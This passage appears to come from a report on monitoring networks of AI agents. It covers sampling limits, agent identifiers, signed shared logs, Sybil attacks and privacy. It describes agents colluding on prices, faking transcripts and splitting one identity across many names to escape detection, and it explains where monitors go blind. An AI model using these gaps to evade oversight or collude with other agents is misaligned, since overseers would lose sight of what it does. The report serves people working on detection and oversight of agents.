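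Payment companies have begun to recognise agents. Mastercard's Agent Pay, launched in Australia in January 2026, identifies agent purchases to the seller and both banks, according to Reid and colleagues. But most agent activity involves no payment. Only 2.3% of agent visits in June 2026 were to checkout and payment pages, according to figures from the security company HUMAN cited in *W3C and the State of the Web in the AI Era* (Le Hegaret, 2026).

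Regulators see even less. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) notes that the EU's AI Act relies largely on reports that companies make before a product goes on sale, and argues for ongoing access to information about agents' behavior. Nothing like the Consolidated Audit Trail exists for agents.

A platform shared by several companies can see contacts that no single company could. Reid and colleagues suggest, for example, that a marketplace watch for matching price rises among sellers' agents and suspend those involved. On the open web, no platform sits between the agents, so by default nobody can see enough to monitor them, and nobody has the job of doing so. Reid and colleagues list three alternatives: joint monitoring by organisations that volunteer, statistical methods for partial data, and federated aggregation, in which each organisation shares only summaries of its data. They describe all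 three as at an early stage, with no settled institution to run them.

Outsiders can also search public traces, which is how researchers found the DseWiki posts. *Signals in the Noise* (2026) evaluates this approach and concludes that serious monitoring would need other sources too.

### What a random sample leaves out

Suppose an observer sees a random 10% of agents and only the contacts between them. An edge is visible only if both its ends are in the sample, so the observer sees about 0.1 × 0.1, or 1%, of all edges. A group of 50 agents that are all in contact with each other has 50 × 49/2, or 1,225, edges, of which about 12 will be visible on average. About one time in nine, the sample includes two or fewer members of the group, and so at most one edge. More typically, it includes about five members, all in contact with each other, which could be any small project team.

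Each agent's visible degree is about a tenth of its real degree. More than half of agents with six contacts will seem to have none, although a hub with 105 will still stand out with about ten. In the earlier example where 1% of agents are hubs, R is 2.15, but putting the visible degrees into Newman's formula gives 0.215, so a fault that can spread widely would seem sure to die out. Dividing by 0.1 corrects the error, but only if the sample is random and the observer knows what share of the population it covers. An observer on the open web usually doesn't know that share or whether the sample is random.

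Sampling can also make communities impossible to find, because it lowers the average degree and so raises the detection limit. For two equal groups, this limit is the share of an agent's contacts that must be inside its own group for the groups to be detectable. If agents have 100 contacts each, a 10% sample reduces the average to 10 and raises the limit from 55% to 66%. If they have six contacts each, the average falls to 0.6 and the limit rises above 100%. No algorithm could recover the two groups from the visible edges, even if the groups had no contact with each other.

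Sampling also hides the links between failures in a cascade. Suppose a fault spreads from agent to agent until it has affected 300, which takes 299 transmissions. An observer who samples 10% of agents would see about 30 of the failures but only about three of the transmissions, because a transmission is visible only when both agents are in the sample. Nearly all the failures would seem to have started independently, so contagion would look like a common-cause failure. The observer would also often miss small cascades entirely, since a cascade of ten agents has a 35% chance of including no sampled agents. Anyone watching for growth in the average size of outbreaks would therefore have too few small ones on record.

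### Choosing what to observe

Recording all of an agent's contacts, including those with agents outside the sample, helps a great deal. An observer then misses an edge only if both ends are outside the sample. Choosing hubs helps even more:

| What the observer records | Share of all edges seen |
|---|---|
| Contacts between a random 10% of agents | 1% |
| All contacts of a random 10% of agents | 19% |
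| All contacts of a random 1% of agents | 2% |
| All contacts of the hubs, which are 1% of agents | 32% |

The last row uses the same example network, where hubs have 17.5% of edge-ends, so the share is 1 − 0.825², or about 32%. With the second method, the observer would see about 233 of the group's 1,225 pairs instead of 12.

If one member of a group is already suspected, following its contacts is a better way to find the others than any random sample. In the group of 50, one member leads directly to the other 49. But following contacts reaches hubs too often to give a fair sample of the population, so random samples are better for estimating how common something is.

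Which agents an observer can see usually depends on who owns them. If all 50 members belong to one company, that company can see all 1,225 contacts. If they are spread evenly over ten companies, only 100 of the contacts are between agents at the same company. Each company also sees its own side of 225 outside contacts, so together the ten have a record of every contact. They can combine these records only if they use the same name for the same agent.

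### Identifiers and shared logs

*Visibility into AI Agents* (Chan, Ezell et al., 2024) assesses identifiers, real-time monitoring and activity logs as ways to make agents more visible. An identifier shows that an agent is involved in an interaction, and may show which one. It can also link to an "agent card" that lists details such as the agent's tools, goals and operator.

*Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, Wei and colleagues, 2025) proposes giving every running copy of an agent its own ID, because two copies of the same program can have different users and behave differently. If an agent split a harmful task among sub-agents, their IDs could link them back to the original agent. Existing identifiers can't do this reliably, because a login token works for only one service, and internet addresses change and may be shared by several users. The proposal also includes identity binding, which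 links an agent to a legally responsible person or company. An intermediary could hold that name and release it only when necessary, for example in a legal case.

With common identifiers, companies could join their logs. Reid and colleagues describe a shared log in which each company cryptographically signs the record of its own agents' actions, so that others can detect later changes. A contact between two companies' agents should then appear in both companies' records, and a mismatch would reveal an error or omission. But a signature doesn't prove that a record is true, so a company could unknowingly sign a transcript that its agents had faked.

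### What companies had adopted by late 2026

*The 2025 AI Agent Index*, published in February 2026, found that 21 of 30 agents had no documented practice of disclosing by default that they were AI. Only ChatGPT Agent signed its web requests. *Explaining Web Bot Auth* (Rijo, 2026) describes a protocol for such signatures. The operator signs each request with a private key and publishes a matching public key, which websites use to check the signature. *Meta's Muse agent gains a signed ID in a quiet test* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Meta began signing some of its Muse agent's requests around 12 October, but that few carried a signature by the end of the month.

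These signatures identify the service that sent a request, not the individual agent. On a website's map, all signed Muse agents would merge into one node that looks like an enormous hub. Cloudflare, which protects websites from unwanted traffic, now addresses this with a Hashed User ID. *Websites pay for nearly all 14 AI agent problems, Cloudflare argues* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the ID lets a website block one abusive account without blocking everyone else who uses the same agent service. The solution is only partial because one account may still run many agents.

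Standards for identifying individual agents are less advanced. Flanagan (2026), in *What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent?*, reports that engineers at a recent meeting of the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which sets internet standards, were still discussing how to distinguish a piece of software from a running copy of it. Agent Name Service's *Verifiable identity for AI agents* offers an open specification with a public log of registrations, but the specification is still a draft. Reid and colleagues point out that the underlying cryptography is mature, but there is no widely trusted organisation to issue credentials to agents.

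### One agent under many names

Identifiers are much less useful if one agent can obtain several. A hub with 105 contacts could divide them among 21 names, each with five contacts, and look like 21 ordinary agents. It could also use each name to recommend the others to other agents. Security researchers call this a Sybil attack. Accounts can far outnumber their owners, as on Moltbook, where the average owner had dozens.

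Reid and colleagues suggest linking every agent to a verified person, allowing each person only one main credential, and searching for accounts that behave alike. These links would show that 21 names had the same owner, though not that the owner had done anything wrong. But people who run agents on their own computers have no obvious place to register them, and nobody can make them do so. Those with something to hide are the least likely to volunteer. Chan and colleagues (2024) suggest that banks and other services could refuse agents without identifiers, at least for risky actions, which would give operators a reason to register without affecting most ordinary browsing.

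### Privacy, trade secrets and pooled data

Identifiers that help analysts join records would also let others follow people. Flanagan's example is an agent looking for a flight that suits its user's medical condition and gets them to a job interview without their employer finding out. No single website needs to know all of that, but a shared identifier could let several websites piece it together. Chan and colleagues warn that less anonymity could also discourage whistleblowers, and that leaked logs could help attackers choose targets.

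Companies also have reason to object, because a record of their agents' contacts could reveal their suppliers, customers and plans. Chan and colleagues note that by 2024 some cloud providers were offering business customers language models without stored logs. These providers can still check activity as it happens, but nobody can trace a cascade afterward. Monitoring could also concentrate power. A few companies provide most cloud computing, so watching all their customers would mean watching much of society.

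Companies could pool data without handing over their full records by sending an intermediary coded identifiers in place of names, as the Consolidated Audit Trail does for investors. The intermediary could then join the edges from different companies into one network and ask for a name only when it had good reason. But an unusual pattern of contacts can sometimes reveal who is behind a code.

Chan and colleagues also suggest data trusts, in which representatives of users decide who gets access, and differential privacy, which adds random noise to statistics so that they reveal very little about any one record. Differential privacy suits detecting large cascades much better than finding small groups. If the noise typically changes each count by about 10, it would hide five colluding agents at one company but not a jump from 200 failures an hour to 1,000. To find small groups, an investigator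 would probably need identifiable records, which Chan and colleagues would release only for a compelling reason or with the approval of an independent adjudicator.
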